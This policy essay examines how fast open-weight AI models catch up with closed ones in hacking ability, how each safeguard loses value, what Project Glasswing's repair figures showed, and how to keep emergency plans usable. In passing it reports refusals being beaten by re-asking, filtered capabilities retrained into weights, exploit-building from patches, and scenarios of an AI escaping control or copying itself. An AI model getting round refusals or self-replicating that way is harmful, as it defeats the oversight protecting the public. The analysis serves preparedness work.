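In 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. This made that model harder to misuse, but Anthropic had no control over what people might do with other companies' models. A safeguard on one model protects the public only while nobody can get the same help elsewhere without a safeguard. Many AI safety measures are therefore temporary, even if they have no stated end date.

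That date depends on the diffusion gap, the time from the first model with a capability until models with that capability are widely available without restrictions. Analysts usually measure the gap up to the first open-weight model of similar ability, because users can remove such a model's safeguards.

### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains how AI capabilities spread. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. More developers can then afford that level, while those with the largest budgets use the same savings to reach levels nobody has reached. A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at a company that spends heavily, which gives everyone else some time to prepare.

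If cost alone determined the gap, it would be easy to calculate. Let C be what the leader spent, B a follower's budget, and r the factor by which the cost falls each year:

gap in years = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(r)

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind, and one six months behind would need 58% of the leader's budget. By most estimates, open-weight developers are three to seven months behind, so either they spend more than half as much as the leaders or they have other ways of catching up.

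Better methods are one way a capability spreads. Researchers publish techniques and change employers, and developers learn from a rival's success which problems are solvable. The Chinese company Z.ai announced the GLM-5.3 model less than two months after GLM-5.2, and built both on the same base model. It said that "every gain comes from post-training", the refinement that follows the main training run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

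A developer can also copy from a stronger model through distillation, in which it asks that model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's developer can ban accounts it suspects of this, but a copier who works slowly may look much like an ordinary customer.

Theft spreads a capability even faster, because someone who steals a model's weights has its abilities at once. If the thief publishes the weights, everyone else has those abilities too. A developer can legally have the same effect by releasing its model with open weights.

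### Why estimates of the gap differ

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists the closed models with the nearest scores: GPT-5.4 from March with 157, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April, with 162 and 165. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

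The gap in overall ability looks shorter. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures do not contradict each other, because a model can be closer to the leaders in general ability than in hacking. Estimates also depend on when they are made, and the gap is narrowest on the day a model is released. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day every day after that because nobody released a better open-weight model.

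Raschka also counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos Preview would not count, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. For a government, the time available to act includes the months when defenders have such a model and the public does not.

The estimate of how far open models lag can double depending on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, or the models may have seen the answers during training.

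Britain's AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks in summer 2026. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on 70 short hacking tasks. On simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack unaided, it matched one almost seven months older. AISI trusts the second result less because it has few such networks. This gap of four to seven months was smaller than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released in 2025. Epoch's later figure is slightly longer, but it comes from different models and tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again.

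A model that trails the leading models by only a short time can still be much less capable if they are improving quickly. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

Someone preparing for AI cyberattacks should use the cyber figures and plan on the short end of the range, about four months. The cost of running the models will not add much time. According to an estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models that fit on consumer hardware match the leading models within a year, but criminals need not wait for these because they can rent larger machines. One attempt on an AISI network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

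### How each safeguard ages

The table sorts common measures by what happens to them once an open-weight model has the capability they were meant to contain.

| Measure | How it ages | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a model only to chosen organisations | Collapses at once | The company can do it again with its next model |
| Checking users and banning suspects | Collapses at once | Catches careless offenders |
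| Training a model to refuse | Collapses at once | Deters casual misuse |
| Protecting the parameters from theft | Collapses for that capability | Protects newer capabilities |
| Removing dangerous training data | Fades | Some weakness stays in the model until someone retrains it |
| Chip controls | Fade | Limit how many copies an attacker can run |
| Repairing software flaws | Keeps most of its value | A repaired flaw is closed to every model |

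Access limits, user checks and bans depend on every user going through the developer, which nobody has to do with a downloaded model. No emergency order can recall the copies. Refusal training remains in the downloaded file, but it is easy to defeat. V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

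These safeguards lose their value only for abilities that people can get elsewhere, and the company's model may be more capable than the alternatives. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index in October, eleven points above GLM-5.3. A criminal could use GLM-5.3 for the abilities that a score of 160 represents, but Claude's safeguards still restricted access to abilities beyond that level. The same applies to protecting a model's parameters from theft. Guarding a two-year-old model that open-weight models have overtaken is nearly pointless, but theft of the newest model would close the gap.

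Chip controls lose their value more slowly. A country that can obtain only a fixed number of chips can train better models with them each year as methods improve. To keep holding back the same capability, a government would have to tighten the controls continually, until they covered computers that ordinary businesses need. The controls still keep some value, because an attacker with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many copies of a model at once, however good the model is.

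### Removing dangerous training data

Removing dangerous material from a model's training data has an advantage over other safeguards, because the effect remains when people download the model. Suppose a developer leaves material on cyberattacks out of a new model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would otherwise have reached. Its predecessor scored 30%.

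In that case, filtering doubles the failure rate from 10% to 20%, which would be a nuisance to an attacker who needs many steps to succeed in a row. But the model keeps five sixths of its gain over its predecessor. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering may work better against biological weapons, which depend more on specialised facts.

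Someone with the weights can also train the missing material back in, for much less than it cost to build the model. An attacker who finds the filtered model too weak can choose another one. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. Filtering may still be low-regret if the model stays as useful for ordinary work, but it would delay attackers much longer if every leading open-weight developer did it.

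### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use the gap in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to defenders and withheld it from the public. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. At the launch, Anthropic warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

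Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the project's partners, about 50 of them, had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

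On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

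A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its safeguards passed questions on some topics to an older, weaker model. The first partners had therefore had nine weeks before the public got a comparable model, and the organisations that joined in June had had one week. Both groups kept an advantage after the launch, but only as long as the safeguards stopped ordinary customers from using Fable freely for hacking.

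The next stage came when people could download a comparable model. In August Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Anthropic had done on a larger scale. In Z.ai's own tests, the model beat Fable 5 at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed it at turning flaws into working attacks. Z.ai then released the weights. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, regards GLM-5.3 as the open model that reached Mythos Preview's level, which would put the gap at roughly five months. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still five points below Mythos Preview in mid-October, more than six months after the Mythos announcement.

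### How many flaws maintainers repaired in time

The public can see only part of the repair work. Microsoft or Cisco may fix a flaw in its own products without saying that Mythos found it. Anthropic (2026) does publish counts of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security site, preserved some of the May figures.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
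|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower number of repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 217, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the lower figure covers entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the higher one covers every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

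A simple sum shows how much of a repair job fits into the gap. If finishing all the repairs would take M months at a steady pace, and the gap is G months, then:

share repaired in time = G ÷ M, up to a maximum of 100%

Between May and November, maintainers repaired about 100 of the flaws a month. At that pace, repairing all 5,087 reported flaws would take about 51 months. Maintainers would repair 6% of them in a three-month gap, 13% in a gap of six and a half months, and less than a quarter in a gap of a year.

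At the other extreme, more than 100 developers worked on Firefox's 271 fixes for roughly two months, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), so even the shortest estimate of the gap was long enough to finish them. The blogger pancake maintains radare2, a free tool for analysing software, as a hobby and mostly alone. In October Anthropic's scanner sent the project 372 reports, and pancake spotted no false alarms among them. If each took one working day to fix, fixing them all would take about 18 months, and just over a third would be done within six and a half months. Defenders with the same model and warning can therefore fare very differently, and those with the fewest staff fare worst.

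The sum gives every flaw equal weight, but maintainers who repair the worst flaws first will remove more than 13% of the danger with 13% of the repairs. Many reports also describe minor problems or no real problem. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. VulnCheck says the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities.

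Other errors make the sum too optimistic. It treats the number of flaws as fixed, but maintainers received about 650 new reports a month and repaired about 100 flaws. Better models will also find flaws that earlier ones missed. For example, before the 372 reports arrived, pancake had already fixed everything an OpenAI tool had found earlier in the year.

A released fix also protects nobody until people install it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. Because Firefox's code is public, an attacker can read a security fix before users receive the update and work out which flaw it closes. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 can do this. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a victim only had to visit a web page to be attacked. M therefore has to include the time until users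 install the fix, and developers should keep the interval between publishing a fix and shipping it as short as they can.

In May Anthropic said that a serious bug in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. But over three weeks, business customers using its security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, about thirty times the open-source rate. These customers had paid staff and did not need to coordinate with outsiders. Their flaws may also have been simpler, since the customers used a weaker model. Even so, the difference suggests that paying people to review and repair open-source software could shorten M considerably.

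### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the general case for using the gap this way in an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. She calls the time between the first sign that a capability is possible and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". As a capability becomes cheaper to reach, keeping it from every bad actor would take increasingly intrusive controls over computers and the people who use them. Toner would rather accept that it will spread and use the buffer to make society harder to hurt. On this view, a test of a leading company's model mainly forecasts what anyone will be able to do some months later.

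Glasswing is the best trial of the idea so far, and the results are mixed. Defenders had a buffer, and those with enough staff used it well. But by 2 November, with GLM-5.3 already public, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them. Toner's argument holds only if defenders can finish the work within the buffer, or at least start it before the buffer opens, as they would have to with a hospital's old computers.

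### The case for prolonging the gap

If six months is too short, governments and companies can try to lengthen it. Companies can protect their weights and block distillation. Open-weight developers can delay releasing their weights while defenders use the model, and governments can restrict access to advanced chips.

At 100 repairs a month, one extra month would allow repairs to only about another 2% of the reported flaws. But the number of repairs understates the value of delay. If attacks that depend on the new capability would cost $50 million a month, delaying them by a month saves most of that sum even if nobody repairs anything.

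Delaying the spread of a capability matters more when defenders have no equivalent of a software patch, as with an engineered disease that has no vaccine yet. For biological weapons, delay may be the main protection available, so a government can reasonably accept more expense and inconvenience for each month of delay than it would for ordinary hacking skills.

Withholding weights also burdens people who would have done no harm. As AISI notes, organisations can run open-weight models on their own computers without sending data to anyone, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on them not to change. Some safety research also needs the weights. One developer's restraint protects the public only until a rival releases something similar, which is about a month if the two companies are a month apart.

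### Do restrictions mostly burden defenders?

Opponents argue that restrictions hinder the wrong people. Project Glasswing reached about 200 organisations, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small company that looks after hospital computers was not a partner. It could use Fable 5, but safeguards that stop an attacker from getting a working exploit can also stop a technician who wants one to test a repair. Anthropic offers verified professionals a version with fewer restrictions, but technicians have to know about the scheme and apply.

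In April, the restrictions kept Mythos Preview's capabilities from nearly all criminals and most defenders. Once GLM-5.3 was available to download, criminals could get similar help with few refusals, while a technician who stayed with Fable still faced its safeguards. The safeguards then burdened defenders as much as before but provided much less protection.

Some critics thought this point had already come in June. The security writer Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that nobody could limit powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users anymore. That seems premature, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, was well behind the strongest closed models. The argument was much more plausible two months later.

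In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights in April. He expected more cyberattacks but no sudden change in kind, and he saw little sign of disaster in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. He also sees open models as a counterweight that helps defenders.

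Widely used software then had a rush of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. Lambert largely kept his view but wrote that he was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was a poor word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He wrote that the disruption had so far mainly affected companies that run large digital products, and that public infrastructure had not gone down.

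VulnCheck's figures give this view some support. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. But that number might be low either because the danger was exaggerated or because the head start worked, since maintainers had heard about the 442 flaws and many had fixed them. The list would also omit any flaw that only an attacker's model has found.

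The disagreement is partly about timing. A restriction on hacking help does the most good in the first months, when few people outside the leading companies can get the same help, and does the most harm to defenders after that. Governments and companies could therefore set a condition for relaxing each restriction, using the same kind of test that triggers a safeguard. When independent testers find that an open-weight model matches a restricted model's hacking ability, the restricted model's developer could offer that level of help to any verified defender within 30 days and keep its strictest controls for anything its newest model can do beyond that level.

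## Keeping prepared plans usable

A condition for relaxing a restriction works only if somebody is still checking whether it has been met. Draft laws, emergency orders and lists of standby testers can likewise become outdated without anyone noticing, because nobody uses them until there is an emergency.

If one official in five changes jobs each year, there is only a 33% chance that all five people named in a plan will still be in their jobs a year later. Contact details and definitions also go out of date. A plan from September 2024 that listed the US AI Safety Institute as a contact would now need updating, because the institute has been renamed. Equipment expires, and the threat may differ from the one the planners expected.

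The earlier formula for the value of shelf work can include this decay. Let q be the chance that the plan works when officials open it:

value of shelf work = q × A × P(S ≤ W < L) − c

In the invented example of the testing law, the draft had a 35% chance of averting a $10 billion loss. If neglect cut q from 90% to 50%, the draft's expected value would fall by $1.4 billion, fourteen times what it cost to prepare and hold.

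### Britain's influenza plans

Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In October 2016 the government tested its plans in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal with more than 950 participants. In *Module 1*, Baroness Hallett (2024), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes the scenario as the seventh week of an outbreak that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

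The exercise showed that the health service, social care and the services that handle deaths could not expand enough to cope. Participants also relied on memories of the 2009 swine flu outbreak instead of the written plans. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

A ministerial committee ordered a programme of repairs in February 2017, and a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board started work on it the next month. Officials missed their deadline of early 2018, and the committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government was preparing for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union.

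Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Brexit. A senior official had warned in August 2017 that the programme lacked resources. Ministers defending the Brexit work said it had brought in about 15,000 extra staff whom the government could redeploy. It also increased stocks of critical medicines. These gains did not replace the missing plan for social care.

Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. A neglected plan can therefore be worse than no plan, because a minister who believes that others are handling a problem may stop asking about it.

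### What officials had finished by 2020

According to a peer in Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020), Hancock said on 7 May 2020 that officials had assured him all the recommendations had been carried out. A month later, a health minister told the House of Lords that the government had "accepted and taken on board" all of them (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

However, an internal table from that June, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published, shows that officials had fully dealt with eight of the 22 lessons, partly dealt with six, and were still working on the other eight. At a rate of eight lessons in 44 months, fully dealing with all 22 would have taken about ten years.

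| Work | What existed by June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | A draft bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act |
| Research on public reactions | Standby contracts, one of which officials had activated for Covid-19 |
| Hospital triage and extra capacity | Internal briefing papers, but no published guidance for hospitals |
| Staff absence | A checklist for businesses, which officials had paused sharing |
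| Collection points for antiviral drugs | Agreement in principle, but no final list of sites |
| A single account of how all the plans fit together | Not written, because officials had paused it for the Brexit work |
| National influenza strategy | Still the 2011 version |

Officials had marked the lessons on triage and staff absence as complete, so even the figure of eight may be generous.

The research contracts stayed the most usable. Officials reviewed them periodically and, after Cygnus, widened three of them to cover other dangerous infections, so a contract written for influenza was ready to use for a coronavirus.

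Most of the other preparations stayed focused on influenza. The government acknowledged in *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus* that it had not designed the exercise to consider other pandemics or ways to prevent widespread transmission. Ministers had asked in February 2017 for a range of scenarios and for more radical ways to control transmission, but officials left both out of the board's work plan. Before 2020, no British exercise rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

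Carrying out all 22 lessons would therefore have left large gaps. Hallett's judgement that Britain would have been "far better prepared" refers to the lessons of all past exercises, several of which had raised testing, tracing and isolation. Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, dealt with MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow a new disease with pandemic potential. Local government could not do so either, because its national association did not learn of Alice until 2022.

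### Supplies that expire

Britain also had a stockpile of protective equipment, set up after the 2009 outbreak. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) describes its state at the start of the pandemic as "perilous", with shortages of vital items and large quantities of expired stock. The UK's governments then bought about £14.9 billion of protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. A good stockpile would have given them more time to choose, though it would not have prevented all the waste, because they would still have had to buy more while prices rose daily.

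The US stockpile had a similar problem. The government distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks, during the 2009 pandemic and did not replace most of them. In early March 2020 it had about 12 million left, plus some 5 million past their expiry date. Health officials estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion in a severe year-long pandemic, so the usable stock was less than 0.5% of that.

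Rotation prevents much of this decay. A stockpile of 50 million masks that last five years needs 10 million new ones a year. If hospitals take the 10 million oldest masks each year for everyday use, none expire.

Some AI preparations also expire. A simulated network for testing models' hacking skills loses most of its value as a warning once models can beat it every time. Governments can keep other tools usable by using them in ordinary work. For instance, standby testers could examine routine releases, and officials could send minor requests to AI companies through the channel they would use for a shutdown order.

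### AI exercises so far

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry talked through a simulated crisis without operating real systems. CISA held a second exercise that September. The exercises led to a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies could voluntarily share information about such incidents. CISA said little publicly about what the players had been unable to do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the playbook fixes those problems.

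RAND has run exercises on more extreme events, including a "Robot Insurgency" scenario in which players acting as senior US officials faced a major cyberattack without knowing at first who or what was behind it. They had trouble choosing a response until they knew whether they were dealing with a hostile state or an AI out of human control. A government with a separate plan for each case would not have known which to use, so it would need a first page of steps that make sense in either case, such as isolating the affected networks.

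These exercises mainly tested discussion and decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether anyone could switch off a data centre or reach the right engineer at night. Wasil and colleagues recommended updating both the plans and the means of carrying them out when drills expose limitations, which requires drills realistic enough that the plans can fail.

Britain's recent exercises have mostly concerned dangers other than AI. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report published in July, describes Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, and a home defence exercise planned for 2027, but announces no exercise for an AI emergency. Hallett had recommended publishing a report within three months of each exercise. The government used the initial findings from Pegasus in a strategy published in March 2026, but does not expect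 to publish the exercise report until winter, at least eight months after the strategy.

### Why joint readiness lacks money

Several companies and agencies would have to work together to respond to an AI crisis. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that they all have reason to spend too little on preparing. Suppose a joint drill costs £2 million and would save ten organisations £1 million each in a later crisis. Together they would gain £8 million, but any one that paid for the drill alone would lose £1 million, so each waits for another to pay.

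AI companies also earn more from speed than from readiness, and vague plans leave them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. A detailed plan would show which trade-offs a company intends to make and would limit its managers' discretion. Warning indicators are also hard to maintain because they need constant data and specialist staff. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, monitoring shrinks to periodic check-ins too infrequent to give early warning.

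Mengesha's main remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would maintain a library of AI crisis scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for how they would respond. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two companies each expecting the other to warn hospitals.

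Organisations with good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and the auditing standards.

The bonds give companies a reason to set their triggers so high that they will never fire, because a company loses money if it ignores its trigger. The authority could reduce this problem by setting minimum triggers, but that would turn a system based mainly on disclosure into regulation. Rewards for good plans might also produce polished documents rather than readiness, as in Britain in 2019. The authority should therefore give more credit for performance in drills than for the quality of the filing.

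Mengesha's comparison with nuclear safety and pandemic rules shows that shared procedures are feasible, but not that this registry would work. A small trial could test that cheaply. Five AI companies and two cloud providers could file plans for one scenario, such as a model copying itself to rented computers, and then rehearse it together.

### A maintenance routine

Each plan needs a named owner and a deputy, with a handover whenever either leaves. Mengesha and colleagues found that in Britain no body was named to decide which capabilities departments need for AI crises. The UK Government's (2025) update on the Inquiry's recommendations describes internal plans that divide responsibility for each catastrophic risk between the Cabinet Office and a lead department. Those plans would be a natural place to name an owner for this work.

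Hallett recommends reassessing the national emergency strategy and holding a pandemic exercise at least every three years. That is too slow for AI, because models in AISI's tests went from their first success on a weakly defended network to repeated success on AISI's hardest network in eight months, less than a quarter of that time.

The owner can set the interval by listing the assumptions that would ruin the plan if they failed:

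longest review interval = (score at which the assumption fails − current score) ÷ fastest plausible monthly rise

Suppose a plan to protect hospitals is sound only while open-weight models succeed in fewer than 30% of simulated attacks. If the best model now succeeds in 18% and that rate could rise by six percentage points a month, the plan's owner has to check again within two months. Legal powers and the division of responsibilities change more slowly, so a yearly review may be enough. A serious incident, a new law or an important new model should prompt an immediate check.

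Calling every number in the plan without notice one evening takes about an hour and would expose most out-of-date contacts. A tabletop exercise every six months could test decisions. Once a year, people should carry out the hard steps, such as shutting down a test copy of a model and moving its users to a backup.

After each exercise, the owner needs a list of fixes to the plan, with a person responsible and a deadline for each. Hallett would allow six months to publish this action plan. The Cabinet Office's *Lessons Management Guidance* (2024) has separate steps for assigning, monitoring and evaluating improvements. Evaluation matters most, and someone other than the person who made the fix should do it. For example, if British officials had asked a hospital to use the new triage guidance, they would have found that the hospital didn't have any.

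Another emergency will probably interrupt the work. The Cabinet Office has had to reorder its priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. When staff move to a more urgent job, the owner should record which repairs have stopped and set a date for restarting them. A pool of trained reservists would also help, and Dunton (2026) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that Hallett wants one for emergency purchasing.

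Plans should expire unless the owner renews them after a successful test. Mengesha and colleagues describe how US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the government's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. If an AI plan relies on ordering one company to switch off its model, it should lapse once an open-weight model can do the same harm, or be narrowed to cover only that company's newer abilities. Officials should archive the old version because parts of it may be useful again.

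Few governments publish what it costs to keep emergency plans usable. Britain is spending £3.5 million in 2026/27 on a programme to strengthen emergency planning in five areas, an average of £700,000 each. The programme covers local leadership and coordination for every kind of emergency, so maintaining one AI plan should cost much less, excluding equipment and standby staff.

### Britain's audit of 23 capabilities

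Governments can also audit all their crisis capabilities together. For its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, the Cabinet Office assessed all 23 of the UK government's response capabilities against its reasonable worst-case scenarios. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. Officials have also assessed local readiness for emergencies such as cyberattacks, telecoms failures and excess deaths, looking for gaps between local and national plans.

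Auditing plans together is a good way to find weaknesses they share. If the plans for a cyberattack, a flood and a power cut all rely on the same telecoms engineers, an audit of each plan alone may miss the overlap. The audit could also cover AI if officials added suitable scenarios. Britain's risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues consider the assessment the only way Britain could currently prepare for such an emergency.

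But the assessment is internal, and the government has said only that it is "addressing the systemic findings". Outsiders cannot see which capabilities did badly or whether anyone has fixed them. The audit also depends on the kind of worst-case scenarios that Hallett wanted governments to rely on less, though officials plan to change their risk assessment from 2027.

Hallett's preferred check was an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers avoided committing to it. The Cabinet Office is instead developing panels of outside experts to examine its plans for the most serious risks, and ran a pilot in December 2025. The panels could provide useful criticism, but the government can ignore it more easily if it chooses the experts and controls publication.

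### Telling a usable plan from a paper one

An outsider can learn a lot about a plan from six questions.

| Question | Usable plan | Paper plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the call tonight? | A named person answers | The number reaches a department or an empty post |
| Who has practised it? | The people who would have to act, within the past year | Only senior officials, around a table |
| What is still broken? | A list of repairs with names and deadlines | A statement that the government accepted every recommendation |
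| What would make it useless? | A specific assumption that someone checked recently | Nobody has written this down |
| Does the equipment work? | Someone can open the store and switch it on | There is an inventory |
| What happened to the work during the last emergency? | It stopped and restarted on a set date | It stopped |

A government can answer most of these questions without giving away secrets. Where it cannot, a legislative committee or an auditor with security clearance could ask them in private and publish the number of overdue repairs.
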